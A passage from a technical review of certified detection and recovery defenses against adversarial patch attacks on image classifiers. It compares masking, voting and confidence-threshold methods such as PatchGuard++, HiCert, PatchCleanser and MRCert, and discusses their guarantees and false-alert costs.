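Suppose that only one mask, M₁, gives the wrong answer on the clean photograph, and that the attacker puts the patch where M₁ alone covers it. The third step of the proof gives f(x'_M₁) = f(x_M₁) = 100. If the attacker can find a patch that makes the classifier also predict 100 without a mask and under the other 35 masks, all the predictions agree and the rule raises no alert. The clean photograph causes a false alert because one prediction differs from the rest, and the attacker removes that disagreement by making the others wrong too.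 The sign in the example has several wrong masked predictions, and the report shows a patched version of it that evades detection this way.

If the classifier is wrong under one mask, the proof fails only for patch positions that no other mask covers. In the set of 36 masks for a 224-pixel image, each mask covers 33 × 33 = 1,089 of the 37,249 patch positions, so the proof still holds for at least 97% of them. To avoid an alert, the attacker must also produce the label that the classifier gives under M₁. In the example, a patch at that position could turn 50 into 100 without an alert, but not into 80. The image still loses its certificate, because the attacker can choose the position.

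Some kinds of image are especially likely to fail certification. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels on images of traffic signs measuring 32 by 32. With an ordinarily trained classifier, the four masks over the centre raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. These masks hide the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test was certified. Certification in that study requires correct answers under every pair of masks, which is stricter than the condition for detection, but a single mask is enough to hide the number.

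An image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, because there may be no single patch that pushes the unmasked prediction and all the other masked predictions to the same wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* tested this with an attack that had full access to the classifier. With 32-pixel patches, the attack produced a wrong label without an alert for almost all the uncertified ImageNet photographs and more than a quarter of the uncertified traffic signs.

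## Variants of certified detection and their cost in false alarms

With 36 masks and a patch covering 2% of the image, one-mask agreement leaves about 30% of ImageNet photographs uncertified and raises false alerts on 16% of the photographs that the classifier labels correctly. Later designs change what the masks hide or which disagreements trigger an alert. Better masks and better classifiers lower both figures, but changing the alert rule mostly lowers one and raises the other.

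### What the masks hide

The detector in *PatchGuard++* masks the network's internal features instead of the image. It uses BagNet-33, a network in which each feature depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels, called its receptive field. A patch p pixels wide can therefore affect at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where r is the width of the receptive field and s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring features. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, w is 8, so a mask of 8 by 8 features can remove everything the patch has influenced. The program computes the features once and repeats only the cheap final step for each mask. On CIFAR-10, this takes about a hundredth of the computation of Minority Reports.

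PatchGuard++ also ignores disagreement from masked predictions that are unsure. If c(z_M) is the classifier's confidence in its label for the masked image z_M, the rule is

alert on z if f(z_M) ≠ f(z) and c(z_M) > τ for at least one mask M

This avoids many false alerts, but the certificate requires every masked prediction to be correct with confidence above τ. Otherwise, the attacker could put the patch where the only correct prediction is ignored for low confidence. On ImageNet, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.3 raised the share of images PatchGuard++ certified against a 2% patch from 28.0% to 45.4%. It also reduced clean accuracy, which here counts every alert as an error, from 62.9% to 56.1%. These figures are low partly because a network restricted to small receptive fields is a weaker classifier.

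*ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of masks by pruning the network to keep only the strongest activations in an early layer. Pixels that feed only the discarded activations can't affect the label, so the program needs to mask only the remaining areas. In the fastest setting, this takes 25 masks instead of the 36,481 positions that Minority Reports would have to try.

With 15% of the activations kept, the pruned network labelled 74.6% of ImageNet images correctly without the detector and 58.7% with it. That drop implies false alerts on about a fifth of the correctly labelled images. The certified accuracy was 54.9%.

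ScaleCert's guarantee is also weaker. The other methods try a fixed set of masks, but ScaleCert uses the strongest activations to choose which regions to check. These activations depend on the input, so a patch can influence the choice. Han and colleagues prove a theorem for their method but concede that the algorithm may fail on rare examples that violate their assumption. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* describes the guarantee as not deterministic for this reason.

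Two other methods use vision transformers, which split the image into tiles, usually 16 by 16 pixels. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three tiles in each direction. *PatchCensor* therefore hides blocks of 3 by 3 tiles by preventing the other tiles from using information from them. Moving the block one tile at a time across a 224-pixel image gives 12 × 12 = 144 masks. Transformers still classify images well when tiles are missing, so a standard pretrained model certified 67.2% of ImageNet images without extra training.

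*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) used the same kind of mask but dropped the hidden tiles from the computation. Its model was a masked autoencoder, which learns during pretraining to fill in missing parts of images. It certified 74.6%, with a clean accuracy of 83.7%. Under one-mask agreement, a correctly labelled image that isn't certified always causes a false alert, so these results imply false alert rates of about 18% for PatchCensor and 11% for ViP.

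The 16% figure at the start of this section also comes from a masked autoencoder, but with 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. ViP's masks are 48 pixels wide, which probably explains part of the difference. A defender can thus reduce false alerts by using more and smaller masks, which means running the classifier more often. Li and colleagues also tried using fewer masks, replacing the squares with full-height bands. For the smallest patches they tested, this cut the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds. With 2% patches, it lowered certified accuracy from 74.6% to 70.6%.

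False alerts become much more common when the defender allows for larger patches. PatchCensor raised alerts on about 20% of all clean ImageNet images when it had to guard against patches covering 0.5% of the image, and on 61% when the patches covered 25%. Traffic signs were harder for PatchCensor, which raised alerts on 59% of the clean signs in GTSRB with 2% patches and no extra training. Training the model on images with missing tiles reduced this to 29%.

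Covering a second patch causes even more false alerts. Li and colleagues prove that one large mask can always cover both patches if it can wrap around the edges of the image, so that a mask running off the right side continues on the left. For two patches of up to 33 pixels, the mask has to span 10 of the 14 tiles in each direction, which hides about half of the image. Certified accuracy was 33.3%, which implies false alerts on about 60% of correctly labelled images.

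*CrossCert* runs two different recovery defenses and compares their answers instead of relying on one-mask agreement. It certified 64.8% of ImageNet images for detection, fewer than PatchCensor or ViP, and it is much slower because it runs both defenses. But it gives a stronger guarantee for some images, which matters when an attacker wants to cause alerts.

### Wrong labels and changed labels

These methods define certified detection in two ways. For McCoyd's group, PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert, the certificate guarantees an alert whenever the patched image gets a wrong label (f(x') ≠ y). For PatchCensor, ViP and CrossCert, it guarantees an alert whenever the patch changes the predicted label (f(x') ≠ f(x)).

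The two definitions are equivalent if the classifier labels the clean image correctly, because then f(x) = y. They differ on images the classifier mislabels. Suppose it labels a sign warning of a cliff as "no speed limit", but some masked predictions disagree, so the system raises an alert. An attacker can then add a patch that makes all the predictions agree on "no speed limit", so the alert disappears and the car receives a dangerous label. The second definition doesn't count this as a successful attack, because the label is the same as before.

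Certified accuracy does not show this difference because it counts only correctly labelled images. In the ImageNet test with 36 masks, 6.6% of all photographs got the same wrong label both unmasked and under each mask. Only the second definition certifies these photographs, although the system mislabels them without an alert even when there is no attacker.

The first definition is better for judging safety, because a car that acts on a wrong label is in equal danger whether or not a patch changed that label. The second definition is still useful because it separates the damage done by a patch from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and anyone can check it without knowing the true label.

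Definitions also vary on whether a certified image must itself pass without an alert. PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert require this. HiCert, proposed in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, does not, which is how it certifies many more images.

### HiCert: treating low confidence as evidence

Under one-mask agreement, a single wrong masked prediction costs an image its certificate. HiCert's designers observed that such wrong predictions usually have fairly low confidence. They added a confidence threshold τ to both the alert rule and the certification rule:

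alert on z if, for at least one mask M, f(z_M) ≠ f(z) or c(z_M) < τ

certify x if, for every mask M, f(x_M) = y or c(x_M) < τ

The system raises an alert unless every masked prediction agrees with the unmasked one and is reasonably confident. A clean image x with true label y is certified if no masked prediction is both wrong and confident. The theorem guarantees that the system then raises an alert for every patched version x' with f(x') ≠ y.

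The proof starts like the one for one-mask agreement. Some mask M* covers the whole patch, so x'_M* and x_M* are the same image. There are two cases:

1. The prediction for x_M* is correct. It is then also correct for x'_M*, while f(x') is wrong. The two labels differ, so the system raises an alert.
2. The prediction for x_M* is wrong. Because x is certified, its confidence must be below τ. The confidence for x'_M* is the same number, so the system raises an alert even if the attacker has made all the labels agree.

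The classifier receives the same input under M* with or without the patch, so it computes the same label and the same low confidence. The attacker can raise the confidence of only the other predictions.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a 50 km/h sign under 35 masks but labels it 100 under the 36th, with 60% confidence. An attacker places a patch in the area covered by the 36th mask and changes every other prediction to 100. One-mask agreement raises no alert because all the predictions now agree, but HiCert with τ = 0.8 does, because the confidence under the mask that covers the patch is still 60%. If the classifier had been 95% confident in the wrong label, the attack could have succeeded, and HiCert would not have certified the image.

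The proof does not assume that f(x) = y, so HiCert can also certify images that the classifier gets wrong. Images certified this way always trigger an alert, even without a patch, because the theorem covers the unpatched image too.

PatchGuard++ ignores low-confidence predictions, while HiCert treats them as a reason for an alert. The table compares both methods with one-mask agreement on ImageNet, using the same masked autoencoder, a 2% patch and 36 masks. The classifier's clean accuracy is 82.5%. The last column gives the share of clean images that are labelled correctly, certified and free of alerts.

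| Rule | τ | Certified accuracy | False alert rate | Correct, certified and silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| PatchGuard++ | 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% |
| One-mask agreement | none | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert | 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert | 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert | 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies almost every image the classifier labels correctly, but raises an alert on nearly half of them. The share of images a system can use with a guarantee and without an alert falls from 69.3% to 42.4%.

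That share is the same for PatchGuard++ and HiCert at any threshold, because both certify and accept a correctly labelled image if every masked prediction is correct with high confidence. They differ on correctly labelled images for which some masked predictions have low confidence and none is wrong with high confidence. These make up 39.6% of all images at τ = 0.8. PatchGuard++ accepts them without a guarantee, while HiCert certifies them but raises an alert on every one.

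HiCert is the same as one-mask agreement at τ = 0, and at τ = 1 it certifies every image by always raising an alert. Between these settings, each added point of certified accuracy brings more false alerts as τ rises. Raising τ from 0 to 0.5 adds 8.6 points of certified accuracy and 9.6 points of false alerts. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 4.1 points of certified accuracy but another 23 points of false alerts, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.4 and 35 points respectively. The HiCert paper suggests 0.8 for safety-critical uses, but a threshold near 0.5 looks like a better compromise unless false alerts do very little harm.

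Even without an attack, the extra alerts help by flagging more of the classifier's mistakes. One-mask agreement raises no alert on 37.9% of the clean images that the classifier gets wrong, compared with 6.1% for HiCert at τ = 0.8. Accuracy on the images that cause no alert rises from 91.3% to 97.5%. Rejecting low-confidence predictions would presumably achieve some of this, but without any guarantee against patches.

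Certified accuracy can also obscure the rise in false alerts when a detector covers more kinds of patch. In a test on 5,000 images with a total patch area of 1%, HiCert's certified accuracy at τ = 0.8 was 82.0% for one square, 81.1% for one rectangle of any shape and 80.2% for two squares, while its false alert rate was 47.1%, 55.6% and 61.2%, respectively. With two squares, the system raises an alert on most of the images it has labelled correctly, though the HiCert paper calls the increase modest.

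### Attacks on the uncertified images

The attack that evaded one-mask agreement on almost all uncertified ImageNet photographs was part of a larger test that also covered HiCert and PatchGuard++. HiCert's designers took 500 images from each of three datasets and optimized patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide, using 80 random starting patterns per image and up to 150 steps for each pattern. They counted an attack on an image as successful if the patched image got a wrong label without an alert after any step.

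Against one-mask agreement, the attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the ImageNet images at every patch size. It also succeeded on 19% to 28% of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on 7% to 19% of the traffic signs. Against HiCert, it succeeded on at most a fifth of the images in any dataset. In one ImageNet setting, HiCert with τ = 0.8 withstood the attack on 94% of images, compared with 67.2% for one-mask agreement and at most 49.4% for PatchGuard++ at the same threshold.

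The attack used the classifier's gradients but ignored the masks and the alert rule. An attacker who included the masked predictions in the objective could probably do better, especially on the traffic signs. But the test gave the attacker up to 12,000 versions of each patched image and counted the best one. Someone who had to print a single sticker and couldn't test it against the detector would succeed less often.

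PatchCensor had already reported an example of such a success. The system made 122 predictions for a photograph of a mud turtle, 69 of them "mud turtle" and 53 "terrapin", another kind of turtle. With a patch added, all 122 predictions were "terrapin" and the system accepted the image as verified. Mistaking one kind of turtle for another is harmless, but the speed-limit signs fail in the same way.

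### Ten attacks among 10,000 images

Attacks are rare in most settings, so even a moderate false alert rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a system processes 10,000 images that the classifier would label correctly without a patch, and ten of them contain one. At a false alert rate of 16%, the other 9,990 images produce about 1,600 false alarms. Even if the detector catches all ten attacks, only 0.6% of its alerts are real:

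10 / (10 + 0.16 × 9,990) ≈ 0.006

For half of the alerts to be real, the false alert rate would have to be about 0.1%. PatchGuard++ comes close, at 0.2%, with the masked autoencoder and τ = 0.9. That rate would cause about 20 false alarms, but the certificates would cover fewer than two of the ten attacks on average.

The 16% also leaves out images that the classifier gets wrong. With these included, one-mask agreement raises alerts on 24.1% of all clean ImageNet images. Many of the additional alerts are useful because they flag a wrong label, even though no attack caused the error.

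In the same example, if the ten patches are on randomly chosen images, one-mask agreement's certificates cover 8.4 of them on average, and HiCert's at τ = 0.8 cover 9.9. HiCert also raises about 4,900 false alarms, compared with 1,600 for one-mask agreement, which is about 2,100 more for each additional attack covered. If attacks on uncertified images usually succeed, as they did on ImageNet, HiCert is worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm.

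HiCert looks better if the attacker can choose the image. Such an attacker would pick only uncertified images, and one-mask agreement could then miss all ten attacks. Correctly labelled but uncertified images make up 0.5% of the total with HiCert and 13.2% with one-mask agreement, so HiCert leaves the attacker far fewer targets.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how the system is used. The HiCert paper describes a checkpoint where staff give less scrutiny to items that pass without an alert. At τ = 0.8, about 43% of clean images would pass, which could still save a lot of work if the staff would otherwise inspect everything. The same false alarm rate would be a more serious problem for a car, which couldn't rely on about half of its road sign readings.

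The HiCert paper also suggests taking several photographs in quick succession to deal with noisy alerts. As with any system that combines frames, accepting an object when only one photograph raises no alert helps the attacker, while requiring that none of them raise an alert can add false alarms.

### Attackers who want an alert

Some attackers may need only an alert, for example to stop a delivery robot or return control of a car to its driver. Certified detection makes this easy because, on a certified image, any patch that causes a wrong label must also cause an alert. An ordinary adversarial sticker therefore reliably triggers one.

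An attacker may be able to cause an alert without changing the returned label. Under one-mask agreement, the attacker can do this by changing a single masked prediction while part of the patch is visible. Under HiCert, the attacker can do it by pushing the confidence of one masked prediction below τ, which an ordinary sticker over part of the object might do. A high τ therefore makes it harder to cause an error without an alert but easier to cause an alert.

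Provoking an alert gives an attacker little new power over a single road sign, because a vandal can already disable the sign by covering it with paint. The risk is greater if many alerts go to the same people. A group carrying stickers through a checkpoint could keep the inspectors busy, and the inspectors might then check other people less carefully. Even without such attackers, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes frequent use of the fallback as a weakness of certified detection.

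A proof of detection covers only the alert, so the safety of the whole system depends on the fallback. PatchGuard++ would return control to the driver, and PatchCensor suggests either that or a cautious manoeuvre. For this to be safe under attack, the fallback has to meet several conditions:

- It must not depend on the label that triggered the alert, or on a majority of the masked predictions, because the attacker may control both. A map of speed limits or a human who looks at the sign would be more independent.
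- It must have enough capacity for an attack as well as for ordinary false alerts. If inspectors can barely handle alerts on 16% of images, an attacker who causes more can overwhelm them.
- It must work in the time available. At 90 km/h, a car travels 23 metres during the 0.92 seconds that PatchCensor needs for one image in the comparison by Li and colleagues, and the driver still has to react after that.
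- Its result must be acceptable even if an attacker can trigger it at will. Braking hard is a poor response to an unclear sign on a motorway, since a sticker could then cause a collision without ever producing a wrong label.

Detecting the patch helps little if the fallback can do as much harm as a wrong label. A driverless car has to find a safe action on its own, and slowing down or stopping is not safe everywhere.

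Ordinary certified detection can't guarantee that a patched image will pass without an alert. CrossCert can do so for some images through unwavering certification, which guarantees that every patched version keeps the clean image's label and causes no alert. This guarantee relies on CrossCert's recovery defenses, so it can cover only images whose label the system can recover despite any allowed patch.

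## Recovering the correct label, and how it relates to detection

Checking one-mask agreement can show that an image's predictions conflict, but not which prediction is correct. The minority is correct when the one mask that covers the patch on a stop sign gives "stop" and the other 35 give "speed limit", but the majority is correct when one mask happens to hide the object in a clean photograph. An attacker who knows the masks can imitate either pattern. Certified recovery, which guarantees the true label, therefore needs either much smaller views of the image or more masks.

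### Interval bounds and voting

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defense against patches, using interval bounds. Their program lets every pixel under a possible patch range from black to white and calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron in the next layer could take. It carries these ranges through the network to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the true label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no patch at that position can change the answer.

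The calculated ranges are usually much wider than anything a real patch could cause. For example, subtracting a quantity from itself always gives 0, but if the quantity is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the network needs compute-intensive training to keep the ranges narrow. Xiang and colleagues list the method as computationally infeasible on ImageNet.

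Levine and Feizi (2020) used voting instead. Their classifier sees one vertical strip of the image, with everything else blanked out, and votes for a label. Moving the strip across a 224-pixel image one pixel at a time, and wrapping around at the edge, gives 224 votes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, state the condition for a certificate. A patch p pixels wide can touch at most

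Δ = p + b − 1

strips of width b. At worst, the attacker moves all Δ of these votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2Δ. The leader is therefore safe if

n₁ > n₂ + 2Δ

where n₁ and n₂ are the two labels' votes on the clean image. With a 32-pixel patch and strips of 19 pixels, Δ is 50, so the leader must be more than 100 votes ahead. If it leads by 165 to 59, the worst attack leaves it ahead by 115 to 109.

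PatchGuard and BagCert, both from 2021, apply similar reasoning to a network's features. Like the detector PatchGuard++, they use networks with small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The final step then limits how much those features contribute to the result. This takes a single run of the network, but the small receptive fields lower clean accuracy.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) returned to voting and replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Transformers suit this task because they can skip the blank tiles. Li and colleagues improved the results by starting from a masked autoencoder, and Chen's group improved them by training a transformer in stages to reconstruct the area around a strip. The table gives the results on ImageNet for a 2% patch.

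| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strip voting with a convolutional network | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Strip voting, Salman and colleagues | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Strip voting, Li and colleagues | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| Strip voting, Chen and colleagues | 78.6% | 41.7% |

Better networks roughly tripled the certified accuracy of strip voting, but the method has an inherent trade-off because the narrow strips that keep Δ small show the classifier very little of the image. A 19-pixel strip covers 8.5% of the image, and most of the 224 strips have to be recognizable on their own.

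### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser, from Xiang's group, goes back to giving the classifier nearly the whole image. It uses the same covering set of masks as one-mask agreement (36 by default). If the predictions differ from mask to mask, it adds a second mask to decide the label.

In the first round, the program classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. It notes the most common label, the majority, and every mask that gives a different label, the dissenters. In the second round, it takes each dissenting mask in turn, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks on top. The program returns a label in one of three ways:

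1. If all the first-round predictions agree, it returns the label they agree on.
2. If they don't, but some dissenter's label stays the same under all 36 added masks, it returns that dissenter's label.
3. If no dissenter passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a stop sign has a patch on it, and the classifier predicts "speed limit" under 34 masks, "yield" under one and "stop" under the one that covers the patch. The program keeps the "yield" mask in place and adds each of the others in turn. One of them covers the patch and changes the label to "stop", so the program discards "yield". It then tests the "stop" mask the same way. That mask already hides the patch, so each added mask only covers more of the clean image. If the classifier still recognizes the sign each time, all 36 predictions are "stop", and the program returns that label.

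The guarantee holds for any clean image x that satisfies two-mask correctness:

f(x_MN) = y for every pair of masks M and N in the set

Here x_MN is the image with both masks painted grey, and y is the true label. M and N may be the same mask, so the condition also requires the true label under each single mask. Now let x' be any patched version of x, and let M* be a mask that covers the whole patch. Each of the three ways of returning a label gives y:

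1. The first-round prediction under M* is y, because x' and x are identical under that mask. If all the predictions agree, they agree on y.
2. Suppose a dissenting mask M passes the second round. One of the added masks was M*. With M and M* both in place, nothing of the patch is visible, so the prediction is f(x_MM*) = y. Since all the predictions in this round agree, the dissenter's label is y.
3. Suppose the program gets as far as returning the majority label, and that label is wrong. Then M*, which gives y, was a dissenter. All its second-round predictions are f(x_M*N) = y, so it passed the test, and the program would already have returned y. The majority label must therefore be right.

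As with one-mask agreement, the proof holds whatever the patch contains. With a standard vision transformer, 62.1% of ImageNet test images satisfied two-mask correctness for a 2% patch. That is higher than the clean accuracy of any of the first three methods in the table. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 83.9%, close to the undefended classifier's 84.8%, because the predictions under the 36 masks usually agree on a clean image and the program stops after the first round.

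The second round can be slow under attack because each dissenting prediction from the first round requires another 36 predictions. An attacker who causes 35 dissenting predictions forces 1,296 predictions across both rounds. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant in which the number of predictions grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with the same guarantee but lower clean accuracy.

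*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without the second round. It arranges the masks so that k of them (usually k = 6) cover each patch position. When the predictions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if no label does. But the attacker may be able to influence every prediction in which the patch is partly visible. If six of those predictions give the same wrong label, that label and the true label both appear exactly six times. If another gives the true label, the true label appears seven times, and the rule may fall back on a majority that the attacker controls.

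Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this rule returns the true label. Their certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% patch therefore isn't comparable to PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The 75.5% figure is close to what one-mask agreement achieves for detection, and may measure much the same thing.

### Recovering from one patch and detecting two

Two-mask correctness, which PatchCleanser needs to recover from one patch, is also the condition for certifying detection of two patches. A defender can apply the masks in pairs and raise an alert if any prediction differs from the unmasked one. Some pair covers both patches, so the certificate requires the true label under every pair of masks.

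The same relation appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose the only valid codes are 11 and 22, and someone changes one digit. A reader who sees 12 knows that something is wrong but can't tell which code it was. If the valid codes are 111 and 222, the reader can correct 112 to 111. The reader could instead report an error for every invalid code without correcting it, which detects up to two changed digits. The reader has to choose between correcting and only detecting, because 122 could be 222 with one change or 111 with two.

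Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved more generally that any detector robust to changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. Tramèr left open whether something similar holds for patches, because patch area is not a mathematical distance. For example, two small patches at opposite corners of an image produce a difference that no single patch of their combined area can cover.

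Counting patches instead of pixels avoids this problem. Let the distance between two images be the smallest number of allowed patches needed to turn one into the other. If one patch turns x into x' and another turns x' into z, then z is at most two patches from x. Tramèr's argument then works with ε = 2.

Let D be a detector that returns either a label or an alert. Suppose that for a clean image x with true label y, someone has proved two things:

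- D(x) = y, so the detector is silent on the clean image and labels it correctly.
- For every image z within two patches of x, D(z) is either y or an alert.

A defender can recover the label of a patched image x' by searching every image that one patch can produce from x' and returning D's label for any image on which D raises no alert. The search always succeeds because the attacker changed only one allowed region, so one of the candidates restores the original image x. It can't return a wrong label because every candidate is one patch away from x', and therefore at most two patches away from x, where D gives either the correct label y or an alert.

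The argument proves that a recovery method exists, but the method as stated would take too much computation to run. A 32 by 32 patch has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each and 37,249 possible positions, so the number of candidates has about 7,400 digits. Gradients could guide the search, but Tramèr notes that finding a silent input for a neural network is an intractable optimization problem in general. An incomplete search would still be safe for a certified image, since any label it found would be correct. If it found none, the system would have to raise an alert.

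PatchCleanser can be seen as a way to keep this search small. Its candidates are the 36 masked copies of the input, and its second round applies one-mask agreement to a masked copy. Two-mask correctness ensures that the detector won't flag the copy with the patch hidden, so PatchCleanser doesn't need to restore the missing pixels. However, the classifier must classify the image correctly under two masks, each larger than the patch.

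Conversely, a system that provably recovers from one patch can be turned into a detector for two. The detector raises an alert on an input if any one-patch change to it would alter the label that the recovery system returns. If an attacker has added two patches to x, removing one of them gives an image that is one patch away from both x and the input. The recovery system labels that image y, so the detector either returns y or raises an alert. Again, the full search is impractical, but masks provide a shortcut. Almost all of the 62.1% of images that PatchCleanser certifies would qualify for detection of two 2% patches. Li's group certified only 33.3% for that task, using a different network and one large mask instead of pairs of masks.

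Tramèr wanted to check whether published detection results were plausible. For 12 of 14 detectors of adversarial examples, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The results for one CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier had reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks. The same check would apply to a patch detector only if its designers claimed robustness to two patches. Success in detecting one patch doesn't imply that the correct label can be recovered at all, as the codes 11 and 22 illustrate.

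### The cost of recovery on ImageNet

Detection requires less than recovery, so it should certify more images, but published figures can exaggerate the difference. The table compares methods for a 2% patch on ImageNet. It includes PatchCURE, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed to make PatchCleanser faster by applying the masks to features inside the network. Its figures come from tests by Zhou and colleagues.

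| Guarantee and method | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, ViP | Masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| Recovery, ViP | Masked autoencoder | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| Recovery, PatchCURE | Modified vision transformer | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| Recovery, PatchCleanser | Vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

ViP, from Li's group, loses 33 points when it returns a label instead of an alert, mostly because it changes method. For detection, it hides less than 5% of the image at a time, but for recovery it votes over strips and hides more than 90%. Li and colleagues explain that square masks don't work for voting because a patch would touch too many of the views. PatchCleanser avoids this problem by not voting, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* notes that masking has overtaken voting for recovering a single label.

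The 21-point gap between ViP's detection and PatchCURE's recovery also reflects several differences between the methods. ViP's network was trained to fill in missing image parts, whereas PatchCURE limits the receptive field of its network's early layers to save computation. Some PatchCURE settings match PatchCleanser's accuracy, but they lose most of the gain in speed.

The fairest comparison is between PatchCleanser, which recovers the label, and the version of Minority Reports, a detection method, that Xiang's group rebuilt with the same transformer and masks. Detection certified up to 74.3% of images, 12 points more than recovery, but this advantage disappeared at the threshold where both had a clean accuracy of about 84%. At that threshold, recovery offered a stronger guarantee without reducing clean accuracy or the share of images certified.

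### Certificates for images that already contain a patch

PatchCleanser certifies clean test images, but Zhou and colleagues want a certificate for an input that may already contain a patch. Such a certificate has to cover every image one patch away from the input, including the clean original. PatchCleanser's check can't provide it when a patch has changed the prediction, because hiding the patch with a mask produces a different label from the unmasked prediction. Adding masks doesn't help as long as every masked prediction must match the unmasked one, which the attacker has changed.

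Their defense, MRCert, lets the comparison start from a masked image instead. It returns a label by the first of these rules that applies:

1. If no pair of masks changes the unmasked prediction, return that prediction.
2. If there is a mask under which the prediction stays the same whichever two masks are added, return the prediction under that mask.
3. If there is a pair of masks with the same property, return the prediction under that pair.
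4. Otherwise, return the unmasked prediction.

The second rule handles an input with one harmful patch, and the third handles an input with two. MRCert has to account for two patches even if the attacker can use only one, because the certificate covers every image one patch away from an input that may already have a patch.

MRCert certifies an input if its unmasked prediction stays the same under every set of three masks, or if there is a single mask M₁ under which the prediction stays the same when any three further masks are added. A harmfully patched image can meet only the second condition. Suppose the classifier gives the clean original its true label under every set of four masks. When M₁ covers the patch, the masked input is identical to the original with M₁ on it. Adding any three masks makes four, so the prediction stays correct and MRCert certifies the patched image. Zhou and colleagues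 call such an original "round-trip certified", because every patched version of it gets both the right label and a certificate.

Each additional mask lowers certified accuracy. The table shows the share of clean ImageNet images that meet each condition, using the same type of transformer throughout.

| Guarantee for every patched version | Masks the classifier must tolerate | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch |
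|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label from PatchCURE | 2 | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| Correct label from MRCert | 3 | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Correct label and a certificate from MRCert | 4 | 38.7% | 15.6% |

Clean accuracy is about 81% for both systems. PatchCleanser would need the same four-mask condition to recover from two patches, since Xiang and colleagues require 2K masks for K patches. On 500 ImageNet images, they certified 45.8% against two patches, each covering 1% of the image, compared with 68.2% against one.

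Voting can also certify patched inputs, because the leading label may still have a large enough margin after a patch is added. But the margin has to withstand two patches, so the simple rule requires a lead of more than 4Δ votes on the clean image. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, that is a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. The voting method that Zhou's group tested achieved 12.1% round-trip certified accuracy at this patch size, with a clean accuracy of only 71.4%.

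Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, which fooled the undefended classifier every time. PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2% of the patched images but could not certify any of them. MRCert returned the right label for 49.0% and certified 24.8%. An operator who chooses MRCert therefore gets more wrong labels but knows that some of the labels are reliable.

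The certificate guarantees only that the patch has not changed the system's label. If the system would have mislabelled the clean original, the patched image can receive a certificate for the same wrong label. An input with more or larger patches than the threat model allows can also receive a certificate, but the guarantee does not cover it.

### When an alert is enough

An alert is enough when someone can check the image before the label is used. For example, a website that screens uploaded pictures can hold a suspicious one for a moderator. A system needs the correct label if it has no such fallback, or if the attacker only wants to make it stop.

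PatchCleanser returns a label but never gives a warning. For the 38% of ImageNet images without a recovery certificate, an attack may produce a wrong label that the operator can't tell from a correct one. The operator also doesn't learn that there is a sticker on the sign.

A system can avoid this by using PatchCleanser's first round as a detector. It returns PatchCleanser's label and adds an alert whenever the 36 first-round predictions disagree. Suppose the classifier gives the true label under each mask alone but not under every pair of masks. An attack might then make PatchCleanser return a wrong label. But the classifier still gives the true label under the mask that covers the patch, so the first-round predictions can't all match the wrong label, and the system raises an alert. The combined system guarantees the right label for images that satisfy two-mask correctness. For images that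 satisfy only the one-mask condition, it guarantees that any wrong label comes with an alert.

This requires no extra predictions. If the 74.3% that Xiang's group measured for detection also holds here, about 11% of the clean images that PatchCleanser labels correctly would trigger a false alert. These alerts would do less harm than in a system that only detects, because each comes with a label that is usually right. A car could slow down and act on the label provisionally while it checks for confirmation. During an attack, though, it could not tell whether the image had a recovery guarantee, so it should not treat the label as proved.

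## What decides how many images can be certified

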